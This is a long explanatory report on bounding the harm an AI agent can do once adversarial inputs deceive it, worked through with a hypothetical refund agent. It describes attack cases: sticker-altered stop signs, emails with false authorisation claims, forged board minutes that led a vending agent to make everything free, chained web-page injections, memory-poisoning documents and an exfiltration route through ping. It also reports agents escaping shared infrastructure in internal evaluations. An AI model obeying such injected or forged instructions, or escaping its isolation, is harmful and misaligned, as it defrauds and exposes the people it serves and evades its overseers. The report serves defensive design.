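# Limiting what AI systems do when adversarial inputs deceive them

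## Why deceived systems need limits on what they can do

AI systems increasingly act on what they read and sense. A driver-assistance system reads road signs through a camera. A software agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it send email, place orders or move money, works through an inbox. In both cases strangers can supply part of the input, so an attacker can supply an *adversarial input*, which is text, an image, a sensor reading or other data crafted to make the system err. If the attack works, the system acts on a *false premise*, an untrue belief about the world or about what someone has authorised.

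A deceived system often acts correctly given the false information it accepted. For example, a shop should refund a customer whose lamp arrived broken, so a system that accepts a forged photograph of a broken lamp will issue a refund, as it should for a real one. The attacker has not broken into an account or altered any code, and the logs record normal operation. The engineering problem is to limit the harm after a deception succeeds, and to know whether a claimed limit would hold.

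Engineers who run water, gas and power networks by computer faced this problem well before language models existed. In 2000 a former contractor's employee used spoofed controllers to open valves in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, releasing a million litres of sewage while the operators at first suspected leaking pipes. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry discussed that case in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (2008) and used the term "deception attacks" for attacks that feed false measurements or commands into a control system. They wanted methods that would, for example, keep a tank's water level between a minimum and a maximum even during an attack. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo distinguished deception, which corrupts data, from denial of service, which blocks it. The idea reached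 AI safety research in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), where Richard Mallah listed the goal of guaranteeing an agent's good behaviour "even when an adversary picks test or production data for it". At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs asked how to put AI systems in a "protective harness" or limit the "blast radius" when something goes wrong.

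### Three deceptions

A well-known adversarial input is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed where to put the stickers so that an image classifier would classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45", and shaped them to pass for graffiti. The classifier made that error in 100% of the images from stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. A car that relied on the classifier would drive into the junction without stopping, though no car did so in the experiment. The researchers had built the classifiers themselves and knew their inner workings, knowledge that real attackers often lack.

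An email can also deceive an AI system with a false claim about permission. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, OpenAI, 2026) reproduces an attack that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among the action items, it states that the recipient's assistant tool "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles from approved compliance systems, although nobody had given that authorisation. It then asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to one of those systems. The attack worked in 50% of tests when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

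The third case was a three-week trial of an AI-run vending business. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs, a startup, set up the business in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. A customised Claude called Claudius chose stock, set prices and haggled with staff over Slack. Joanna Stern's account in the Journal, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), covers two versions. In the first, nearly 70 journalists kept pressing Claudius, one of them by citing an invented company rule, until it had cut every price to zero and the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

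The second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supervised by a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without human approval. For a while it refused to cut prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long posted a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty of "fun, joy and excitement", along with the minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and halted all for-profit vending. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a "fraud attempt". Seymour Cash answered that Long must get one of several named colleagues to confirm the meeting. After the two agents exchanged more messages, Seymour Cash accepted the board's supposed decisions anyway, and everything was free again.

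The trial is weak evidence of how often a well-defended agent would fall for forged papers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes it as red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) and notes that the company had added no new defences against manipulation. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the model lost track of its priorities because the long conversation had filled its context window, the text it can take into account at once. But the episode does show that recognising a forgery is not enough if the system can be argued out of that judgement an hour later. The supervisor was also a poor safeguard because, as Anthropic observes, it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

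The $80 limit capped what one bad purchase could cost, whatever documents Claudius had seen. No comparable limit stopped Claudius from setting a price of zero, which is how the forged minutes caused harm.

### False facts and false instructions

The stickers on the stop sign convey only a false fact, but a sign can also carry a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with deceptive instructions in view of drones and vehicles that use models able to interpret both images and language. One of these was a real robotic vehicle. This is a physical form of *prompt injection*, an attack in which content that a language model reads makes it do something its user did not ask for.

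Injected instructions and false information call for different remedies. An email assistant rarely needs to obey a stranger's email, so a designer can try to stop it from following instructions in incoming text. False information is harder to block because the assistant reads emails to get information. Similarly, a refund agent that disregarded everything customers told it could not handle complaints. Even a perfect defence against injected instructions would therefore not make the agent any less likely to be fooled by a forged photograph of a broken lamp.

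In practice, attackers combine instructions with false facts. The email that OpenAI printed tells the assistant to submit details and falsely states that it has authorisation, which makes the instruction look legitimate. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a milder example, in which text in an apartment listing tricks the AI into thinking it must pick that listing regardless of the user's preferences.

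### Why designers assume that some deception will succeed

Designers can try to prevent deception by training models to recognise attacks or by filtering what the models read. They can also limit how much harm a system can do once it has been deceived. A sensible designer does both, because preventive defences have failed.

Defences against deceptive inputs have a mixed record. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. The company is less hopeful about filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary, because recognising a well-made attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A forged complaint about a late parcel may match a genuine one word for word, in which case no filter that sees only the text can tell them apart. Bo Li of the University of Illinois told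 the National Academies workshop that adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to a specific defence, defeated perhaps 90% of the general defences in image recognition. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University added that after one major machine learning conference in 2018, researchers broke many of its new models in papers for the next one.

These are old results, and models have improved a lot since. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human does, but says relying on this is not always feasible or cost-effective. Even a large improvement may not stop attacks from succeeding, because an attacker can usually try again. If an attack works half the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, a few hundred attempts give the same chance. Real attempts are not fully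 independent, but attackers can use software to repeat them with little effort.

Shadwell and Spânu base their remedy on the way companies treat human staff. A customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards deals with people who may be lying or making threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so other systems cap the refunds any one customer can get. These systems follow fixed rules and take no part in the conversation. Shadwell and Spânu want similar limits on AI agents, combined with an analysis of where attackers can influence a system and which of its actions then become dangerous.

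The analogy between an agent and a human worker is imperfect. A worker who pays a hundred strange refunds in an afternoon will probably get suspicious, and can serve only so many customers. An agent may run in a thousand copies, all vulnerable to the same trick. If anything, this makes fixed limits more important for the agent than for the worker. Andon Labs took a similar precaution to protect people's livelihoods when it later opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), the shop's agent, Luna, hired two workers, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

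### The refund agent

An imaginary online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails and photographs, looks up their orders, sends email, and can refund up to $200 per order. The model decides whether a refund is due. Separate payment software enforces the $200 limit, counting any earlier refunds on the same order toward it.

An attacker buys a lamp for $180, receives it intact, and claims it arrived smashed, attaching a convincing fake photograph. The AI agent handling refunds finds a real order for a lamp, a recent delivery date and a picture of broken glass, and refunds $180 without breaking any rule. The attacker could instead claim that a manager had already approved $2,000 in compensation. The agent might accept that too, but the payment software would still limit the payment to $200.

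### What counts as a bound

A *bound* is a limit on actions or harm that holds for every input in a stated class, under stated assumptions. The $200 limit is a bound because an attacker cannot use any email or photograph to get more than $200 from a single order, provided the payment software works and the attacker cannot tamper with it. It is a *worst-case bound* because it limits even the most harmful input in the class. However, an attacker with 50 orders can still take up to $10,000, and the limit does not restrict what the agent might disclose by email.

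An *expected-loss bound* caps average harm instead. At the National Academies workshop, Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain quoted the computer scientist Butler Lampson as saying that the risk of loss is the probability of a loss times the cost of recovering from it. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims a month, each on a separate order, and 2% are forged. If it pays half of the forged claims at an average of $120, the shop loses about $1,200 a month. That figure is useful for budgeting, but its probabilities depend on the attackers. Once a forgery that works starts to circulate, the share of forged claims might rise to 20% and the agent might pay 90% of them, raising the monthly loss to $21,600. An expected-loss bound holds only if its probabilities allow for such changes. The worst-case loss on the same 1,000 orders is $200,000 in both cases.

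A measured success rate records how often particular attacks worked in a particular test. It doesn't set a bound on how often attacks will succeed elsewhere, and it can overstate or understate the risk. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks meant to hide road signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign from when they detect it until the car passes it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every possible moment of detection. Yet against certain functions the attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Because an attacker can choose the target, the low average understates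 the risk to owners of the vulnerable cars.

Some bounds do allow for chance without trusting the attacker to behave predictably. Cárdenas and colleagues wrote one for denial-of-service attacks. Their attacker can block any *p* communication channels for *q* units of time. The system counts as secure if, for every such attacker, the controller has some sequence of commands that keeps the physical state *x* inside a safe set *P* with high probability at each time step *k*:

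Pr[*x*ₖ ∈ *P*] ≥ 1 − ε

The small number ε allows for random disturbances in the physical process. The condition assigns no probabilities to the attacker's choices, because it must hold for every one of them.

Worst-case bounds involve a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. A refund limit of zero would be perfectly safe but would make the agent useless. At the workshop, Kolter described a more severe version of this tradeoff. His team trained image classifiers for which they could prove that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter the answer, but the provable accuracy on a standard set of photographs was only about 46%. Another participant, Wenke Lee, objected that an attacker might ignore the assumed constraint and use an image very different from those the proof covers. Kolter agreed that the proof held only for a specific kind of attack, but argued that such systems can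 still do well when the assumptions are not exactly right. The refund limit avoids this problem because it holds for every possible email and photograph, whether or not the model judges them correctly.

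## Stating what is claimed, against whom and on what assumptions

A bound that other people can check consists of a class of inputs *X*, a measure of harm *H*, a figure *B* and a list of assumptions *A*.

For every input *x* in *X*, *H*(*x*) ≤ *B*, provided that *A* holds.

For the shop's refund limit, *X* is the set of all emails and photographs an attacker might send about one order, *H* is the total refunded on that order, and *B* is $200. *A* includes the assumptions that the payment software works and that the attacker cannot alter it. Language models are partly random, so the same email can get a refund one day and a refusal the next. *H*(*x*) must therefore be the largest total refund that input *x* can produce, not the average.

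### Inputs: what the attacker can do

A security claim should first state which channels the attacker controls. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the attacker may control any combination of screen content, retrieved content and tool outputs. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves results about a weaker attacker, who writes the emails and pages an agent reads but cannot answer its tool calls. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who runs a search engine, because that attacker could choose each reply after seeing a query that contains the user's private data.

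The number of channels matters because attackers can split an attack between them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Devin, a coding agent. Text on one web page instructed Devin to start a local web server exposing its files and then visit a second page. Text on that page instructed it to open the server to the internet. A filter that inspects each page separately may miss the combination.

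An attack can also outlast the session in which it arrives. In another case from Chang and colleagues, an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot came in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer made it save a malicious instruction to its memory, which affected later conversations. A bound that covers only one session does not protect against this. For the refund agent, *X* must also specify how many emails the attacker can send and how many orders those emails can concern.

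Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, assume that attackers typically cannot see the exact internal security policies. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, its policy and the model that judges doubtful cases. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes that the attacker has the agent's full source code, as is normal in operating-system security. A worst-case bound should assume the attacker who knows more, because rules leak and can also be discovered by testing, as when a customer finds a $200 limit by asking for $201.

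Tests usually cover much less than the *X* that a buyer has in mind. Chang and colleagues classify injections by nine two-way distinctions, such as visible versus hidden and immediate versus conditional. Of the 144 possible pairings of these properties, 19 appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they examined. They also rewrote 40 benchmark cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack. Each rewritten injection stayed on the user's topic, took effect only when a condition was met, and altered only the content of an action. With no added defence, the attack success rate rose from zero to 17.5%.

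### Harm: what each measure hides

Measuring harm in dollars suits the refund agent and makes the total easy to add up. But that total omits the harm done when the agent sends a home address to a stranger or wrongly refuses an honest customer's refund.

Counting disclosed records would include the address, but it would give a password-reset code the same weight as a newsletter subscription. The count also depends on recognising disclosures. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) plant marker strings in secret data and search the model's output for exact copies. They acknowledge that this test would miss a paraphrased secret, so a count of zero does not prove that nothing leaked.

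Engineers can measure how far a physical system is from a safe state, for example by how far the water in a tank rises above its maximum level. But the water level may stay within range while an attacker changes the chlorine dose.

"No unauthorised action" is an attractive measure because software can check each action against a list. However, it misses harm that an attacker causes through permitted actions, such as a refund for a lamp that arrived intact or a payment that the user asked for but the agent sends to the wrong account. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested injections that aim for a plausible but wrong result, such as a workshop announcement that is correct except for a start time moved from 10 to 11 a.m. On language tasks, with three attempts per sample, attacks with a fixed target unrelated to the task succeeded 3.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B,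 a model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks that aimed for a plausible error succeeded 36.7% of the time.

None of these measures records whether anyone can undo the harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates the severity of failures by how reversible they are, how far the harm spreads, how autonomously the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the problem in time. These factors are hard to combine into one number, so a designer will usually do better with several bounds, each with its own *H*. The designer should also report how much useful work the agent still completes because, as Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure.

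### Assumptions: what must work

In security engineering, the *trusted computing base* is the set of components that a guarantee depends on. Calling a component "trusted" means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, not that anyone has good reason to be confident in it.

The user's request usually belongs on the list, since it determines what the agent may do. A user who asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has authorised any instructions an attacker wrote there. The refund agent's trusted instructions come from the shop. Customers talk to the agent as users do, but everything they write belongs in *X*.

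The tool registry lists the tools an agent can call and what each one does. *AgentKernel* (2026) and *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describe systems whose guarantees depend on such a registry. Such guarantees also depend on the tools themselves. Siu and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that places a correct order through a tool an attacker has altered. The tool sends the goods to another address and returns a false confirmation.

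Enforcement code has to check every action that matters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly exempted the network command *ping*. An injected instruction could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that *ping* performs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this attack and also cites a failure of the isolation beneath such code, in which OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards in internal evaluations escaped through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The operating system and the isolation around an agent therefore belong in *A*, with evidence that they work.

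Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and allows for possible backdoors in its weights. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) puts the weights and system prompt inside the trusted base but treats the model's output as untrusted code that needs checking. These positions are closer than they look, because a designer can assume that nobody has tampered with the weights without assuming that the model will recognize a lie. A bound on the harm from deception cannot depend on the model recognizing lies.

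Hempel and colleagues separate what they guarantee from what they only test. Their system, Kairos, runs an agent inside a virtual machine and passes its file and network operations through a monitor. They guarantee that nothing the agent does takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. The guarantee assumes that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker, and that the host computer and monitor work correctly. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right actions, since that depends partly on a language model's judgement. They test this instead, and report that attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7% on the AgentDojo benchmark. Their stated exclusions include escape from the virtual machine, loss of availability and harm done by the agent's written answer alone.

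### Sources and sinks in the refund agent

A *source* is a place where an attacker can influence the system, and a *sink* is an action that is dangerous under that influence. OpenAI analyzes ChatGPT in these terms, on the principle that an attacker needs both a source and a sink. Teaching slides from UT Austin list sources for coding agents, such as emails, web pages and stale files, and sinks, such as the command shell, the network and cloud services.

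To analyse the refund agent, the shop lists everything the model reads and asks who can write it. Customers write the emails and supply the photographs. They may also have typed part of the order record, such as a delivery note. The shop then lists the actions that could do harm, namely refunds and outgoing email. Looking up an order harms nobody directly, but it gives the model personal details that it could put in an email. Finally, the shop traces how each input can affect refunds and outgoing email.

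| Source | Path | Sink | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email or photograph | The model accepts a false claim of damage | Refund | The shop pays for an intact item |
| Order number in an email | The model looks up someone else's order and quotes it | Outgoing email | A stranger learns a customer's address |
| Delivery note typed at checkout | The order lookup returns the note as shop data, and the model believes or obeys it | Refund or outgoing email | Either of the harms above |
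| Wording requested in an email | The model copies it into a message | Outgoing email | The shop sends a fraudulent message |

The delivery note is easy to miss because it reaches the model from the shop's own database. Sinks can be just as easy to miss. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on an AI application that ran in a Mac's Terminal window. Following instructions in a spreadsheet cell, the model only printed a control sequence, but Terminal turned it into a network request containing other customers' data. The refund agent's notes are also a sink if the shop's staff read them in a browser that loads images automatically.

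### What counts as an attack

Siu and colleagues, whose framework appeared in March 2026, argue that an action can be judged only in context. That context includes the user's request, the task's history, the agent's memory, the state of its environment, the authenticated sources and the permissions between sources. They set four requirements. The task must be permitted and the agent must keep to it (task alignment). Each action must serve the task (action alignment). Instructions must come from authenticated sources (source authorisation). Information may flow only where permissions allow (data isolation).

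They define an indirect prompt injection as a combination of two failures: the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action does not serve the task. A recipe website that gives a cooking agent an oven temperature is therefore not attacking it. In words, their formula for a secure action is:

task aligned AND action aligned AND (source authenticated OR action aligned) AND data flow permitted

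The part in brackets is redundant. Any action that is "action aligned" satisfies it, so the formula never rules out an action because of who gave the instruction. This conflicts with one of their examples, in which text on a recipe page makes the cooking agent pay with a particular card. The formula would allow this because the purchase serves the task, but they count it as a violation because only the user should choose the card. A designer who adopts the framework would need a separate rule for such choices.

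The framework also relies on "oracles", ideal functions that determine which inputs acted as instructions, where those inputs came from and whether an action serves the task. Siu and colleagues present these as specifications that real systems can only approximate. They do not claim the four properties are complete.

Other definitions differ on whether a failed attempt counts as a violation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action that the system blocks. The test by Alpay and Alpay records a violation as soon as the model selects a forbidden action, so the same system could score very differently under the two definitions. Dongol counts only leaks that would not occur in an otherwise identical agent immune to injection, so obeying an injected instruction is not in itself a violation. Hijacking an agent without leaking anything is outside the scope of that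 work.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the common definition of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. They consider an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the refund is appropriate depends on whether the approval is real. They argue that many attacks rely on a false claim about the context, such as who is asking or on what authority, that would make the action appropriate if true.

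Whether deceiving an agent with a forged photograph counts as a security violation depends on the definition used. The $180 refund for an intact lamp broke no rule, so it is not a violation in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, and *AgentKernel* would class a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability issue. The refund leaked nothing, so Dongol's definition does not cover it. It would probably also pass Siu and colleagues' tests, because it served the task given the evidence the agent had. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's account comes closest to including it, because the photograph makes the shop's condition for a refund appear to be met when it is not. A product that is secure under one of the other definitions may not protect the shop from this fraud.

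### Why "what the user would have wanted" is hard to define

A shop owner might prefer a simpler standard, that the agent did what its user would have wanted, but this standard must specify what the user is assumed to know. If the user has only the evidence the agent had, the refund for the intact lamp meets the standard, because the shop wants to refund broken lamps and the evidence showed one. The refund fails if the user is assumed to know the truth, but software cannot apply that version of the standard without having the same information.

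Honest requests can also be hard to interpret. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that a request may fit several sequences of actions, with nothing to show which one the user meant. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that even a perfect model could not supply information the user left out. A second model that judges the user's intent has the same problem, and an attacker may be able to deceive it too.

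Designers replace the user's intent with rules that software can check. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The request is translated into permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the agent may already have read text from strangers. The rules can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy as written from the policy the situation requires, and an agent can follow the written policy while breaching the required one.

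Of the 21 production systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval of individual actions and 14 accepted written policies. None checked actions against a model's inference of what the user intended. These counts show what companies find practical, but are weaker evidence of what is safe. Users tire of approval requests. Many written policies are plain-language instructions that the model itself interprets, so an attacker who deceives the model may also defeat the policy.

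### Two claims repaired

A vendor's claim that a filter "blocks 99% of injections" could mean that every attack fails 99 times in 100, or that 99 attack texts out of 100 always fail and the other one always works. In the second case, an attacker would reuse the one that works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the probability that a given attack succeeds, rather than the share of attacks in a test set that succeed.

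The vendor's claim also leaves out whether attackers can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven models as web-browsing agents. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of 1,024 tasks, but success rates rose to between 31% and 95% when each injection was revised in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task. The vendor could repair the claim by writing: "Attackers who knew how the filter worked and could revise each injection up to 64 times reached their goal on *N*% of these 1,024 tasks." This would be a usable measurement, but not an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed.

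The shop might instead claim that its refund agent "cannot leak customer data". A checkable version would be: "No customer's order details will reach an email address other than that customer's own, whatever emails, photographs and delivery notes attackers produce and however well they know the agent's code." Here *H* is the number of customers whose details reach another address, and *B* is zero. The assumptions are that the lookup software returns only orders belonging to the verified sender, that the mail software sends replies only to that sender, that no attacker controls a customer's mailbox, and that both programs and the operating system work correctly. The agent's design so far doesn't enforce the restrictions on lookups and replies, so the shop would have to build both before it could make the claim.

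## Capping permissions, amounts and rates

The shop's refund agent can look up any order and write to any address, but it needs neither power to handle one complaint. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), advised against granting unneeded powers, a rule that engineers call *least privilege*. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes their wording, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also limits the damage from deception, which is a kind of error, because a deceived agent can misuse only the powers it has.

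### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with powers it holds legitimately. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler saved usage statistics in a system directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

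The compiler was acting partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and could not tell the operating system which authority applied to which file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write to it. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a particular object. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user who knows the billing file's name but has no ticket for it cannot make the compiler write there.

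The refund agent becomes a confused deputy when a customer's email quotes somebody else's order number, because the agent is allowed to see that order and the customer isn't. A capability design would build in the two restrictions that the shop's claim about customer data requires. The agent could access only the verified sender's orders, and its reply function would have the recipient already filled in, so it would have nowhere to enter a different order number or address. This doesn't help against the forged photograph of a broken lamp, because the attacker did order the lamp.

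### Sandboxes, allow-lists and credentials

Designers can limit an agent's powers in several ways. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. An *allow-list* names the permitted tools or destinations and blocks everything else. A capped tool rejects requests above a set amount or rate.

A limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect, so the payment service enforces payment limits and the code repository blocks unsafe changes. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may follow them, but it can only propose changes, and the repository's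 rules stop unsafe ones from reaching production.

Allow-lists need maintenance because tools change. A connector that could only read data may gain the ability to write after an update, and a list that allows the connector by name would then allow writing too. A safer list allows individual actions and blocks new ones until someone has reviewed them.

Agents also need credentials, the keys or tokens that prove to other systems that they may act. OpenAI advises issuing short-lived credentials for a specific task and service. A refund token that expires in ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, but a deceived agent can still misuse it during those ten minutes. Another service may still hold a valid token after the agent has stopped, and revoking a token does not halt work already under way. An estimate of how long an attack could last therefore has to include the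 time needed to stop the agent and to revoke its credentials.

### Combinations of capabilities

Some capabilities are much more dangerous in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the content that lead the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. Willison considers avoiding the combination the only safe course for people who combine tools from different makers, and he puts little trust in filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

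The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no private data could still delete files or pay a forged claim. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms, borrowing its name from a rule in Google's Chromium browser project. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

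- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Each permitted pair limits what an agent can do. An email assistant with B and C may read mail only from trusted senders, so a stranger's instructions never reach it. With A and C, it can read mail from anyone but must work without sensitive data, for example in a test environment. With A and B, it can read strangers' mail and the user's inbox, but may send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. An agent can also change pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

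Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but designers must correctly decide which systems are sensitive.

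A more serious criticism is that many useful agents need all three properties. The refund agent needs A to read complaints, B to see orders and reach the payment system, and C to pay refunds and reply. Meta requires supervision in such cases, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". It also acknowledges that the rule fits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A shop that wants automatic refunds therefore has to accept the dangerous combination and limit how much money it could lose.

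### The most the refund agent can lose

OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For refunds, the shop can calculate it. Suppose the payment software allows $200 per refund and 30 refunds an hour, and staff review the refunds every eight hours. If an attacker has enough orders and every claim succeeds, the loss before the next review is:

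$200 × 30 × 8 = $48,000

This is a worst-case bound, so a better model would leave it unchanged.

The shop could reduce its worst-case loss by reviewing refunds more often, but a ceiling on total refunds is more direct. With a ceiling of $5,000 a day, the payment software stops issuing refunds after 25 of $200 each, which takes 50 minutes at the maximum rate. The shop can lose at most $5,000 a day, even if staff miss a review. Holding refunds for a day before paying them would give staff time to cancel fraudulent ones, but it would help only if somebody noticed the fraud.

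If the refund total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after, so the software should count refunds over the previous 24 hours. The ceiling could also let an attacker with 25 orders shut down automatic refunds every day, because honest customers must wait for a human once forged claims have used up the $5,000.

The right level for a cap depends on the volume of honest claims. In the earlier example, the shop received 980 honest claims a month. If it pays them all at an average of $120, they cost about $3,900 a day, so a $5,000 daily ceiling would rarely block honest claims except in busy periods. The hourly limit looks far too high. The shop handles about 33 claims a day, so a limit of 30 an hour lets an attacker get nearly a normal day's claims through every hour.

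If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, all open to the same forgery, they could lose $480,000 in eight hours without a daily ceiling. A $5,000 daily ceiling on each copy would limit the loss to $50,000, and a single $5,000 ceiling shared by all ten would limit it to $5,000.

This danger is not visible in the average loss. Suppose each of ten copies has a 1% chance of being vulnerable to whatever forgery is circulating that day, and that a vulnerable copy loses the full $48,000. The average total loss is $4,800 whether the copies fail independently or together, but the chance of losing all $480,000 is 1 in 10²⁰ if they fail independently and 1 in 100 if they always fail together.

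Copies that share a ceiling can exceed it if they check the total at the same moment. Suppose refunds have reached $4,800 of a $5,000 ceiling when all ten copies check. Each can approve another $200, which would bring the total to $6,800. To prevent this, the payment software must check the total and reserve the money in a single step. A shared ceiling also has to grow with the business. A shop that needs ten copies because it has ten times as many customers would pay about $39,000 a day in honest refunds, and a $5,000 ceiling would block most of them. It could set a ceiling of $50,000, with a much lower one inside it for new accounts.

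### Permissions derived for each task

Fixed caps apply to everything an agent does. An agent that handles many kinds of task needs broad permissions overall, but any one task may need only a few of them. Two systems from 2026 are designed to identify the permissions each task needs.

Web browsing is hard to restrict because the same action, clicking a button, might buy a tie, post a comment or reset a password. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses the structure of the page to tell these apart. A web page is a set of nested boxes, and each button sits inside a chain of them. For every button, link and form field, a language model receives only the user's task and that chain, then decides whether the task requires the element. A malicious product review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision because it is not part of the model's input.

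A second check covers cases in which the chain contains an attacker's text. It works inward from the outermost box, deciding who wrote each layer before it reveals the next. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything inside as written by strangers. An inner layer never gets more trust than the layer around it, and each element gets the lower of the permissions from the two checks, so the labels can only lower privilege. Ordinary code then hides content that the task doesn't need and rejects clicks on disabled elements. If the user asks for a bow tie and a review contains an instruction to reset the password, the account settings button won't work for the agent.

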